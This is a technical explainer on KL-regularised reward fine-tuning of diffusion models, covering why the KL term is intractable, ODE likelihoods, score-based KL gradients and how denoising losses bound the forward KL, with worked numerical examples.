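# KL-regularised reward maximisation for diffusion models: why the KL term cannot be computed directly and how denoising losses stand in for it

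## What is maximised, and what is the KL term for?

A diffusion model generates a sample by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion does this for images, and researchers build similar models for video, molecules and DNA. Developers train such a model on a large dataset until its samples resemble the data, but they often also want the samples to have a particular property, such as matching a prompt or looking good. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from biology, such as RNA with high translation efficiency, molecules that dock well and stable proteins. If a reward function r scores the property, developers can train the model further to raise its average reward. KL-regularised reward maximisation does this while penalising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,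 which measures how far the model's distribution of samples has moved from that of the data or the pretrained model.

### From noise to a sample

Write x_0 for a clean sample and p_data for the distribution it comes from. Noising mixes the sample with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε, with ε ~ N(0, I)

As the time t runs from 0 to T, α_t shrinks from 1 to about 0 and σ_t grows from 0, so x_T is almost pure noise. A common choice is α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, with T = 1. Equivalently, the sample changes continuously and randomly, with fresh noise of strength g(t) added at each time t.

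A neural network with parameters θ takes x_t and t as input and outputs a guess at the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t). Training consists of drawing a clean sample, a time and some noise, mixing them, and penalising the squared error of the guess:

L(θ) = E[ w(t) ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖² ]

This is the denoising loss, averaged over t, ε and x_0 drawn from p_data. The weight w(t) makes some noise levels count more than others.

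No network can bring this loss to zero, because different clean samples can lead to the same x_t. Suppose the data have only two values, −1 and +1, equally likely, and that α_t = 0.6 and σ_t = 0.8. Then x_t = 0.6 could come from x_0 = +1 with noise 0 or from x_0 = −1 with noise 1.5. Bayes' rule gives these two cases probabilities of 0.755 and 0.245. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean of the noise, E[ε | x_t], which here is 0.245 × 1.5 = 0.368.

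That conditional mean carries information about probability. The density p_t of noised samples is an average of Gaussian bumps, one around α_t x_0 for each clean sample. The log of a single bump has gradient −(x_t − α_t x_0)/σ_t², which is just −ε/σ_t. Averaging over the clean samples that could have produced x_t gives

∇ log p_t(x_t) = −E[ε | x_t] / σ_t

The left-hand side is the score, which points in the direction in which a noised sample's probability density increases fastest. In the two-value example it is −0.368/0.8 = −0.46, so at 0.6 the density rises towards the left. Dividing a noise-predicting network's output by −σ_t therefore gives an estimate of the score.

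Many recent models instead predict a velocity, the rate at which x_t changes with t along the noising path. With the schedule above, the velocity is ε − x_0. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that predictions of noise, score, velocity and clean sample convert into one another exactly, and that their squared errors differ only by factors that depend on t. On the 1 − t schedule, for example, the squared velocity error is the squared noise error divided by (1 − t)². As far as the loss is concerned, choosing what the network predicts is therefore equivalent to choosing w(t).

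A sampler draws x_T from a Gaussian and uses the network's prediction at each step to compute a slightly cleaner sample. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) sampler adds a little new noise at every step, so each step is a draw from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the network. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) sampler adds none, so the initial noise alone determines the result. Each sampler defines a distribution over finished samples, p_θ(x_0).

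### Two directions of one divergence

For two distributions p and q,

KL(p || q) = E_{x ~ p}[ log p(x) − log q(x) ]

KL(p || q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same distribution. It is also asymmetric, because it averages over samples from p. In this report, the forward KL is KL(p_data || p_θ), and the reverse KL is KL(p_θ || p_data) or KL(p_θ || p_ref), where p_ref is the frozen pretrained model.

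Swapping the two distributions in a KL divergence can change it from finite to infinite. Suppose the data have probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) over three outcomes, A, B and C. A model with probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has a forward KL of log 1.5 = 0.405, but its reverse KL is infinite because it produces C, which never occurs in the data. A model that produces only A has a reverse KL of log 2 = 0.693, but its forward KL is infinite because it never produces B. The forward KL penalises missing outcomes that the data contain, which is why Lai and colleagues describe it as mode-covering, while the reverse KL penalises producing outcomes that the data lack. Minimising the forward KL is equivalent to maximising the average log-likelihood of the data, which is the usual goal of pretraining.

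Diffusion papers call noising the "forward process" and generation the "reverse process". These names are unrelated to "forward" and "reverse" KL, which refer to the direction of the divergence.

### The objective and its optimum

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the pretrained model and looks for the θ that maximises

E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[ r(x_0) ] − β KL(p_θ || p_ref)

The number β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from p_ref. For a text-to-image model, all of this applies to each prompt separately. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) write the objective in this form in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* and call the penalty a reverse KL.

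The best possible distribution has a closed form, and the way to find it resembles completing the square. Define the tilted distribution

p_tilt(x_0) = p_ref(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z

where Z, the average of exp(r/β) over samples from p_ref, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives r = β log p_tilt − β log p_ref + β log Z. Put this into the objective for an arbitrary distribution p. The two terms in log p_ref cancel, and what remains is

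E_p[r] − β KL(p || p_ref) = β log Z − β KL(p || p_tilt)

Only the last term depends on p, so the objective is largest when p = p_tilt, where that term is zero. Any other p falls short of this maximum by exactly β KL(p || p_tilt). Maximising the reward under this penalty is therefore the same problem as matching the target distribution p_tilt. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, derive the same target with Lagrange multipliers. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) starts from the target, treating alignment as reward tilting, and presents the KL objective as one way to reach it, alongside methods that steer a fixed model during generation.

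For any two samples a and b, Z drops out of the comparison:

p_tilt(a) / p_tilt(b) = [ p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ] × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

If one sample's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds against the other are multiplied by e, about 2.7. A sample that is a thousand times less likely than another under p_ref becomes equally likely under p_tilt if its reward is higher by β log 1000, about 6.9β. The optimum therefore concentrates on the highest-reward samples when β is small and stays near p_ref, with little gain in reward, when β is large. Z is an integral over all possible samples and depends on the prompt, so the reward determines the log-ratio of p_tilt to p_ref only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) starts from this problem.

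Now give A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 3, set β = 1, and let the pretrained model match the data perfectly, so that p_ref = (1/2, 1/2, 0). The unnormalised weights are e/2 = 1.359, 1/2 and 0 × e³ = 0. Dividing by their sum, 1.859, gives an optimum of (0.731, 0.269, 0). The expected reward goes from 0.5 to 0.731 at a KL cost of 0.111. C has by far the highest reward and receives no probability at all. Multiplying zero by exp(3/β) leaves zero however small β is, because any probability on C would make the reverse KL infinite. (A forward KL penalty has a different optimum.)

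### The data or the pretrained model?

That example assumed that p_ref equals p_data. Uehara and colleagues make the same idealisation when they consider a pretrained model that accurately captures the data distribution. Anil and colleagues more carefully define the reference as the distribution of samples the pretrained model actually generates, and they say fine-tuning may correct that model's learning errors.

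The difference between penalising against p_ref and against p_data matters when the reward is large where there are no data. An SDE sampler ends with a Gaussian draw, so its density is positive everywhere, and C has a small probability under p_ref even though it has none under p_data. Suppose p_ref gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between A and B. At β = 1 the optimum gives C about 1%, which is harmless, but at β = 0.3 it gives C 60%. If the penalty were against p_data, C would get zero probability in both cases. A tiny error in pretraining can therefore determine the result when the reward is large enough relative to β.

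The pretrained model and p_data also differ in practice. Anyone with the pretrained model's weights can run it on any x_t and compare its output with that of the network being trained, but p_data is available only as a finite set of samples. Penalties towards p_ref and p_data therefore require different calculations, and we can prove different things about them.

### Why pay for a penalty at all

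The KL term is useful largely because the reward rarely matches exactly what people want. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sorts image rewards into learned models such as ImageReward, which developers fit to a finite set of human preferences, and rules such as text recognition, which check one attribute and ignore the rest of the picture. A learned reward is accurate only near the data it was trained on. Elsewhere it extrapolates, and optimisation tends to find images that it scores too highly.

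Reward hacking happens when the measured reward rises while the samples get worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture. He et al. give an example in which the reward was based on text recognition and the prompt asked for a storefront bearing a given word. Fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for image models, raised the recognition score but produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds. Formally, they call a proxy reward hackable, relative to a reference model, if some model that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference. The definition concerns models that fully maximise the proxy, so a training run may stop well before the damage shows.

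In the three-outcome example, suppose the score of 3 for C is a mistake and its true value is −5, while the scores for A and B are right. Maximising the reward without a penalty puts all the probability on C, which gives a measured reward of 3 but a true reward of −5. The true reward is 0.5 for the pretrained model and 0.731 for the tilted optimum, which avoids C. The penalty worked without any information about which score was wrong because the wrong score belonged to an outcome that does not appear in the data.

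The penalty helps much less when the reward misjudges samples within the data distribution. He et al. point out that if two samples are equally probable under p_ref, the reward alone decides which is more probable at the optimum, so a reward that ranks the worse sample higher also makes it more probable. They therefore apply the penalty only to samples whose score is suspiciously high compared with the scores of two other reward models, and report that penalising roughly 10% of samples was enough to prevent reward hacking. This check depends on the other reward models not making the same mistake.

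The other harm is loss of diversity, when samples for one prompt become more and more alike; its extreme form is mode collapse. Nothing in an average reward favours variety, since a model that always produces the single best-scoring image maximises it. The KL term does favour variety, because

−KL(p || p_ref) = (entropy of p) + E_p[ log p_ref ]

and entropy measures spread. Some loss remains even at the optimum: in the three-outcome example the entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.582. If several kinds of image tie for the highest reward, though, the tilted distribution keeps all of them, in the proportions p_ref gave them, at any β above zero. A model that collapses onto one of them has failed to reach the optimum of its own objective.

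The penalty can also rule out good outcomes. If C's score of 3 had been correct, the same penalty would have thrown away the best outcome available. He and colleagues argue that real reference models are usually mediocre by the standard of the reward, and that staying close to one can block behaviour it lacks. In a toy experiment, they fine-tuned a small network that had learned a mixture of Gaussians. With a large β the reward failed to rise, and with a small β the samples collapsed. *iADD* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for images. Adding a KL penalty made training more robust against reward hacking, but the results did not match those of the paper's own method, which has no such penalty. Because the paper is comparing the penalty with its own method, the result is better evidence that the penalty limits performance than of the size of that effect.

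The results above all concern the distribution of finished samples. Computing the KL term for that distribution requires log p_θ(x_0), which a diffusion model does not provide.

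## Why can the KL term not be computed directly?

A KL divergence is an average, so estimating one should take only samples and two log-probabilities for each sample. For a language model this is easy. The model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The log-probability of the whole text is a sum:

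log p_θ(text) = Σ_i log p_θ(token_i | earlier tokens)

If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09, and its log-probability is −2.41. One pass of the network over the text gives all the token probabilities, and one pass of the reference model gives the text's log-probability under that model. The difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged over generated texts, estimates the reverse KL.

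This works because only one sequence of choices leads to a given sequence of tokens. In a diffusion model, infinitely many sequences of noised samples lead to the same image.

### An integral over trajectories

In an SDE sampler with steps numbered from T down to 1, each step is a Gaussian draw, so the density of a whole trajectory is a product of Gaussian densities. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, write the logarithm of this density as a sum of squared distances between each x_{t−1} and its predicted mean, up to scaling and a constant. *π_RL* (2025), which fine-tunes robot-control models that generate actions by denoising, uses the log-probability of the whole denoising sequence because the log-probability of the final action is intractable.

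The density of the finished sample is the total over all trajectories that end there:

p_θ(x_0) = ∫ p(x_T) ∏_{t=1}^{T} p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) dx_1 … dx_T

The network appears inside every factor, so the integral has no closed form, and Deng and colleagues therefore cannot compute the KL term analytically. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so with 50 steps the integral runs over 153,600 variables. Anil and colleagues contrast diffusion models with language models on this point, because a diffusion model gives the likelihood of each step but not of the result.

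Monte Carlo sampling is the usual way to handle a large integral. Here we could run the sampler many times, stop each run at x_1, and average the density that the last step assigns to the image in question:

p_θ(x_0) = E_{x_1}[ p_θ(x_0 | x_1) ]

The average is correct in expectation, but the last step adds very little noise, so a run contributes almost nothing unless its x_1 is nearly identical to x_0. Suppose x_1 is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and the last step adds noise with standard deviation 0.1. The true density of x_0 is then a Gaussian with variance 1.01 in each coordinate, and we can calculate the estimator's error exactly. At x_0 = 0, the most favourable point, the mean of the squared contributions is 7.12^d times the square of their mean. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 610 runs in one dimension, 34 billion in ten and 10^87 in a hundred. With fewer runs,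 the estimate is usually far too low, and its logarithm is worse still. The idea behind the ELBO is to start at x_0 and add noise, so that every trajectory, read in reverse, ends at x_0.

### A slope is not a height

The network does estimate the score. Adding up this gradient along a path gives the change in log density, so in principle

log p(b) − log p(a) = ∫ from a to b of the score

This gives the difference in log density between two points, but not the density at either one. To find the missing constant, we would need to know the density at some point or use the condition that the density integrates to one, which requires another integral over all possible images. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that a score network does not have to satisfy this condition, which makes it much easier to parameterise than a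 density.

The path also has to cross regions where the network has had no training. For example, suppose two densities both have unit-variance Gaussian clusters at −10 and +10, but one splits the probability equally and the other splits it 90 to 10. The KL divergence of the unequal density from the equal one is 0.368, yet their scores are practically identical wherever either density is likely to produce a sample, because the score inside a cluster depends on the cluster's shape and not on its weight. The scores differ only in a narrow band near 0, where there are no data to learn from at low noise. With enough noise the clusters overlap and the weights do affect the score, so a calculation that uses all noise levels has a better chance of detecting the difference.

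A network's output may also not be the gradient of any function, so integrating it between two points can give different changes in log density along different paths. Suppose the true score in two dimensions is (−x, −y) and the network outputs (−x + 0.1y, −y − 0.1x). Integrating the output from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives a change of −1.1 through the corner (1, 0) and −0.9 through (0, 1). The true change is −1.

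### The exception: the probability-flow ODE

For an ODE sampler, we can compute the log-likelihood. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives the ODE by moving the random part of the process into its deterministic part. Many different SDEs have the same distribution of x_t at every time, and removing all the randomness leaves

dx/dt = v_θ(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s_θ(x, t)

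Here f is the deterministic part of noising, such as shrinking the sample, and s_θ is the network's estimate of the score. If the network predicts velocity, v_θ is its output. This equation, the probability-flow ODE, links each x_0 to exactly one x_T, so there is no longer a set of trajectories to integrate over.

What remains is to track how the ODE stretches space. A small ball of samples carries the same probability throughout, so its density falls as it expands. The rate of expansion is the divergence of the velocity, ∇·v_θ, which is the sum of the derivatives ∂v_i/∂x_i over all coordinates. Solving the ODE from x_0 up to x_T while adding up the divergence gives the change-of-variables formula:

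log p_θ(x_0) = log p(x_T) + ∫_0^T ∇·v_θ(x_t, t) dt

We can check this on one-dimensional Gaussian data with standard deviation 0.5, using the schedule α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t. The exact ODE from data to noise doubles every sample, so x_0 = 0.5 goes to x_T = 1. The standard Gaussian log density at 1 is −1.419, and the divergence integral is log 2 = 0.693. Their sum, −0.726, is the true log density of the data at 0.5.

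The divergence takes the most computation. *Thermodynamic Performance Limits for Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2025) splits it into the divergence of f and that of the network. The divergence of f is easy to compute because f is a simple known function. For the network, automatic differentiation needs one backward pass per coordinate, or 3,072 passes at every solver step for the small colour image. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) applies the same formula to a network that predicts the clean sample, and also notes that an exact divergence is computationally demanding in high dimension.

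Hutchinson's estimator replaces those passes with one. Let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂v_i/∂x_j, whose diagonal sums to the divergence, and draw a random vector z whose entries are independently +1 or −1. Then

E[ zᵀ J z ] = ∇·v_θ

because the off-diagonal terms have random signs and average to zero. If J has rows (1, 3) and (1, −2), the divergence is −1 and the estimator returns either 3 or −5, with equal probability. It is right on average but noisy. Since the KL is an average of log densities, the noise averages out over many samples. It would not average out if we exponentiated the result to get a probability ratio.

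Computing a log-likelihood with 50 solver steps and one random vector per step takes at least 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while evaluating the denoising loss once takes a single forward pass. The KL to p_ref also needs a second solve with the reference network, because its ODE maps the same x_0 to a different x_T.

This calculation is practical for evaluation. Song and colleagues report 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images, matching the best autoregressive models of the time. That is about 6,000 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) per image. A KL penalty is the average difference between two log-likelihoods of roughly this magnitude, so a 1% error in one of them would shift a sample's contribution by about 60 nats. Some of the solver's error may cancel between the two models, but the penalty still requires a much more accurate calculation than comparing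 models by likelihood does.

Training is harder because it requires the derivative of log p_θ(x_0) with respect to θ. Computing this derivative involves differentiating through every solver step and either storing the intermediate results or recomputing them. The divergence is already a derivative of the network, so its gradient involves second derivatives. Song and colleagues say that calling an ODE solver at every optimisation step can take too much computation to be practical for large models. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, likewise say that the exact likelihood can be maximised directly, but that this requires simulating the ODE during training.

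Even solving the ODE without error gives the log-likelihood only for the ODE sampler. Song and colleagues distinguish two distributions that the same network defines, one for each sampler. They can evaluate the ODE's log-likelihood, but not the SDE's. They prove that the two distributions coincide if the network's output is exactly the score of some noised distribution at every time and that distribution ends at the Gaussian from which sampling starts. A trained network satisfies this only approximately, so the two distributions can differ. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) therefore treats the ODE's density as an approximation to the SDE's. If a fine-tuning method generates its samples with an SDE, the ODE formula would give the log-likelihood of a different sampler.

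### What each direction requires

So far the difficulty has been the model's own density. The reverse KL to the data has another:

KL(p_θ || p_data) = E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[ log p_θ(x_0) − log p_data(x_0) ]

The KL term requires the data density at images the model has just generated, and nobody has a formula for that density. Replacing the data distribution with equal probability on each training image would make the divergence infinite, because a generated image will almost never equal a training image exactly.

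We could replace log p_data with a pretrained model's ODE likelihood, but the penalty would then be a KL to that model rather than to the data distribution. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026), which computes ODE likelihoods for individual samples from a climate model, also distinguishes the learned density from the true one. Its accuracy argument bounds the expected error over the data by how far the model is from the data distribution. A reverse KL averages over generated samples instead, and reward training may push these to regions where data are rare and the argument gives little assurance of accuracy.

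Computing the reverse KL to p_ref does not require the unavailable data density, but it does require log p_θ and log p_ref at each generated sample, which takes two trajectory integrals or two ODE solves.

The forward KL needs the least:

KL(p_data || p_θ) = E_{x_0 ~ p_data}[ log p_data(x_0) ] − E_{x_0 ~ p_data}[ log p_θ(x_0) ]

The data density appears only in the left-hand average, which is minus the entropy of the data and does not depend on θ. For the earlier model that gave A, B and C equal probability, the average of −log p_θ is 1.099 and the data entropy is 0.693, so the forward KL is the difference, 0.405. Without the entropy we would not know the KL, but we could still minimise it, because subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged. We can therefore train with only data samples and log p_θ, or a usable bound on it.

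### A gradient without a value

The reverse KL also has a gradient that we can sometimes compute without its value. Suppose a generator turns a noise vector z into a sample in one step, x = G_θ(z), and let q be the distribution it should stay close to. Changing θ affects KL(p_θ || q) by moving the samples and by changing the function log p_θ. The change in the function averages to zero over the model's samples, since total probability always stays at one. This leaves

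∇_θ KL(p_θ || q) = E_z[ (∂G_θ/∂θ)ᵀ ( ∇_x log p_θ(x) − ∇_x log q(x) ) ]

The unknown constants drop out, leaving only two scores. If the generator is x = μ + z with standard Gaussian z, and q is a standard Gaussian, the generator's score is −(x − μ) and q's is −x. Their difference is μ for every sample, which is the gradient of the KL divergence μ²/2 with respect to μ.

The formula also applies when sampling takes many steps, but computing ∂G_θ/∂θ then requires differentiating through the whole sampler. With a one-step generator, computing it takes a single backward pass. Two papers use this in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy (the rule that chooses an agent's actions) learns from a fixed dataset and should stay close to the actions in it.

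*Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) trains a diffusion model on the dataset's actions and then freezes it. The method, SRPO, treats its deterministic policy as a Gaussian with a fixed and vanishingly small variance. The policy's entropy is therefore constant, and the only unknown in the gradient is the frozen model's score. As the variance shrinks to zero, the KL grows without limit, but this gradient stays finite. SRPO averaged 87.1 on nine simulated locomotion tasks, against 88.0 for a policy that samples from a diffusion model. It produced actions more than 25 times faster than various diffusion-based methods.

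In practice SRPO averages the score term over many noise levels, which makes optimisation smoother but changes the problem being solved. At any single noise level the KL is zero only when the policy matches the dataset's distribution, so each penalty on its own has the same minimum. Chen, Lu and colleagues note that once the reward is added, the tilted distribution is no longer the optimum of the averaged objective.

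If the policy is random and its shape can change, its entropy is no longer constant and the policy's own score is needed too. *Diffusion Policies Creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Zhou, 2024) tests a version that estimates this score with a second diffusion model, trained on the policy's generated actions and updated as the policy changes. The paper states that the KL loss cannot be calculated but its gradient can. A developer using the method therefore cannot use the KL to measure how far the policy has moved, or stop training when the KL reaches a limit.

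In their experiments, this version scored 24.1, 15.0 and 3.4 on three locomotion tasks, while their own penalty, which is not a KL, scored 57.9, 99.6 and 89.4. They argue that the KL leads a policy to cover several kinds of action when control usually needs only the best one. But SRPO also uses a score-based KL gradient, and its reported scores on the same tasks were 60.4, 95.5 and 84.4, so the score-based gradient is unlikely to be the cause. SRPO has no second network to keep up to date and no entropy term that spreads the policy out, and either difference could explain the gap.

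## How does a denoising loss bound the KL divergence from data to model?

Minimising the forward KL requires a bound on log p_θ(x_0), which the denoising loss gives if its noise levels are weighted correctly. The derivation starts from the trajectory integral.

### A bound from noised trajectories

For each clean sample, noising defines a distribution over trajectories:

q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) = ∏_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t | x_{t−1})

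It has no parameters to learn, and drawing from it only means adding Gaussian noise. Multiplying and dividing the trajectory integral by q turns it into an average over these trajectories:

p_θ(x_0) = E_q[ p_θ(x_0, …, x_T) / q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) ]

This is exact, but a few very large ratios can dominate the average. Jensen's inequality lets us average the logarithms instead, at the cost of an error whose direction we know. The log of an average is never below the average of the logs. If the ratio is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, for example, the log of the average is 0 and the average of the logs is −0.144. Applied to the formula above, this gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

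log p_θ(x_0) ≥ E_q[ log p_θ(x_0, …, x_T) − log q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) ] = ELBO(x_0)

The gap between the two sides is also a KL divergence, between the distribution of noising trajectories that start at x_0 and the distribution of the model's trajectories that end at x_0. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Lai and colleagues trace this approach from variational autoencoders, which are earlier generative models, through the first diffusion models of 2015 to the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) of 2020. *GUDA* (2026), which estimates how groups of training images influence a model, uses the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood. It notes that in latent models such as Stable Diffusion, x_0 is a compressed encoding of the image. The ELBO then bounds the density of the encoding, not of the pixels.

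### One squared error per noise level

Both p_θ and q are products over steps, so the log-ratio in the ELBO is a sum. The steps run in opposite directions, however, and Bayes' rule is needed to turn those of q around:

q(x_t | x_{t−1}) = q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0) q(x_t | x_0) / q(x_{t−1} | x_0)

When we multiply these over t, most of the factors q(x_t | x_0) cancel between neighbouring steps. What remains is

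−ELBO(x_0) = KL( q(x_T | x_0) || p(x_T) )
 + Σ_{t=2}^{T} E_q[ KL( q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0) || p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ) ]
 − E_q[ log p_θ(x_0 | x_1) ]

The first line has no trainable parameters and is close to zero if x_T is almost pure noise. The last line is the log of a Gaussian density, which is another squared error. Each KL in the sum compares the sampler's step, which depends only on x_t, with the step conditioned on both x_t and x_0.

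Both of these steps are Gaussian. If they have the same variance s², the KL between them is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s². The mean of q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0) is a combination of x_t and x_0, which we can rewrite as a combination of x_t and the noise ε. The sampler uses the same combination with the network's guess ε_θ in place of ε, so x_t drops out of the difference. Writing SNR(t) = α_t²/σ_t² for the signal-to-noise ratio, the KL at step t is

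½ ( SNR(t−1)/SNR(t) − 1 ) ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖²

This is the denoising loss with a particular weight. In the earlier two-value example, the noised sample 0.6 came from noise of 0 or 1.5, and the best guess was 0.368. If the next step raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 10%, the weight is 0.05. The best guess has an average squared error of 0.416, so the KL is 0.05 × 0.416 ≈ 0.021 nats. The KL is positive even with the best possible guess, because the model's step is compared with one that uses x_0.

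The weights vary greatly between steps. *DiffPTS* (2026), which applies diffusion to time-series forecasting, calculates them for a 20-step schedule and finds that they range from 0.06 at the noisiest step to 5.74 near the clean end.

### The bound for the whole distribution

With more and smaller steps, the sum over noise levels becomes an integral. Song and colleagues prove the resulting bound directly for the KL between p_data and p_θ. Write the noising process as

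dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

where dw is fresh Gaussian noise with variance dt. Run backwards from T to 0, the same process follows

dx = [ f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇log p_t(x) ] dt + g(t) dw̄

where dw̄ is the fresh noise of the backward run. An SDE sampler follows this equation with the network's estimate s_θ in place of the true score, and starts from a Gaussian p_prior instead of the exact noised distribution p_T. Their Theorem 1 states that, under regularity conditions,

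KL(p_data || p_θ) ≤ ½ ∫_0^T g(t)² E[ ‖∇log p_t(x_t) − s_θ(x_t, t)‖² ] dt + KL(p_T || p_prior)

where the expectation is over noised data. The integral is a score-matching loss, and the factor g(t)² is the likelihood weighting.

The proof compares whole trajectories. Call the KL between two distributions of trajectories the path KL, and the KL between the distributions of their finished samples the endpoint KL. Discarding everything but the finished sample cannot increase a KL. Suppose two trajectories lead to sample A and two lead to sample B. Reversed noising gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, while the sampler gives them 0.1, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.25. Each process produces A half the time, so the endpoint KL is zero, but the path KL is 0.3 log 4 = 0.416. In general,

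path KL = endpoint KL + average KL between the trajectories leading to the same sample

and the last term is never negative. The path KL is therefore an upper bound on the endpoint KL, and the remaining task is to compute it.

For this, split the path KL at the noisy end. The starting points contribute KL(p_T || p_prior). From a shared starting point, the two processes have the same noise strength and differ only in their drift, the non-random part of their motion. Let Δ be the difference between the true score and the network's estimate. Over a short time dt, each process takes a Gaussian step with variance g² dt, and the means of the two steps differ by g² Δ dt. The KL between the steps is therefore

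‖g² Δ dt‖² / (2 g² dt) = ½ g² ‖Δ‖² dt

Adding these up gives the integral in the theorem. Girsanov's theorem, which gives the probability ratio between two such processes, makes the argument rigorous in continuous time. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe the same step, comparing whole paths instead of only their endpoints, as the basis of convergence bounds for diffusion models.

The calculation requires the two noise strengths to be equal. If they differed, each step, however short, would add a fixed amount to the KL, so the total would grow without limit as the steps became smaller. The theorem therefore covers an SDE sampler whose noise strength matches that of the noising process, but not the ODE sampler. Song and colleagues nevertheless found that whenever two of their training runs differed only in the weighting, the one with the better bound also had the better ODE likelihood.

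### When the bound is exact

Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that the bound becomes an equality when the network outputs the exact scores of the noised versions of some distribution m_0, and the last of these noised versions is the Gaussian from which sampling starts. The same condition makes the SDE and ODE samplers agree.

This is because such a sampler exactly reverses the noising process applied to m_0. Given a finished sample x_0, the trajectories leading to it have the same distribution as the noising trajectories starting from it. This also holds for the reversed noising of real data, so the term dropped in Theorem 1 is zero. When a network satisfies the condition only approximately, we cannot tell from the loss alone how loose the bound is.

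A Gaussian example lets us check both sides. (This is a calculation made for this text.) Let the data be N(0, 1) and the noising process dx = −x/2 dt + dw, so that g(t) = 1. The shrinking and the added noise balance, so the noised data remain N(0, 1) at every time, with score −x. Let the network output the exact scores of N(0, 2) under the same noising. The variance of that distribution at time t is 1 + e^{−t}, so the network's output is −x/(1 + e^{−t}). It differs from the true score by x e^{−t}/(1 + e^{−t}) in size, and x² averages 1 over the data. As T goes to infinity, the prior term vanishes and the integral is

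½ ∫_0^∞ [ e^{−t}/(1 + e^{−t}) ]² dt = ½ (log 2 − ½) = 0.0966

The model generates N(0, 2), and the standard formula for Gaussians gives

KL( N(0, 1) || N(0, 2) ) = ½ (log 2 + ½ − 1) = 0.0966

The two also agree if noising stops early, as long as sampling starts from the model's noised distribution. At T = 1 that distribution is N(0, 1.37). The integral then contributes 0.0744 and the prior term 0.0222, which again add up to 0.0966.

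### Why the loss is not a KL value

The score-matching loss in Theorem 1 contains ∇log p_t, which nobody knows for real data. Training replaces it with −ε/σ_t, the score of x_t given the clean sample. The squared error then has two parts:

E‖s_θ + ε/σ_t‖² = E‖s_θ − ∇log p_t‖² + E‖ε − E[ε | x_t]‖² / σ_t²

The cross term vanishes because the average of −ε/σ_t given x_t is the true score. The second part measures how uncertain the noise remains given x_t. It does not depend on the network, so the denoising loss and the score-matching loss have the same gradient. *From Atoms to Entropy* (2026) uses this decomposition at each noise level to separate the network's excess error from the smallest error any network could achieve.

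That smallest error can be much larger than the KL. For a perfect model of N(0, 1) in the example above, the true KL is zero. The noise given x_t has variance e^{−t}, and σ_t² = 1 − e^{−t}. If we start the integral at t = 0.001, the likelihood-weighted denoising loss is

½ ∫_{0.001}^∞ e^{−t}/(1 − e^{−t}) dt = −½ log(1 − e^{−0.001}) = 3.45 nats

The model that generates N(0, 2) has a loss of 3.55. From only one of these losses, we could not tell whether the model was the perfect one or the wrong one. The constant also depends on where we start the integral. It is 6.91 if we start at t = 10⁻⁶ and infinite if we start at t = 0. For data with 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, as many as a small colour image has, the constant would be about 10,600 nats if we start at t = 0.001.

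Song and colleagues also use a cut-off, starting at a small positive time to avoid numerical instability as t approaches 0. Strictly, the training bound then applies to data and samples with the small amount of noise present at that time.

To bound the log-likelihood of one sample, we have to restore the terms that training ignores. Theorem 3 of Song and colleagues does this:

−log p_θ(x_0) ≤ −E[ log p_prior(x_T) ]
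 + ½ ∫ g² E‖s_θ + ε/σ_t‖² dt
 − ½ ∫ ( g² E‖ε/σ_t‖² + 2 ∇·f ) dt

All the expectations are over noise added to the given x_0. The last line depends only on the noising process, so it is known exactly. For the perfect model of N(0, 1) at x_0 = 0.5, with the same cut-off, the three lines are 1.419, 3.079 and −3.454. Their sum, 1.044, equals −log p(0.5) to three decimals. The average of this bound over the data still includes the data's entropy, so even the complete ELBO is not a KL value.

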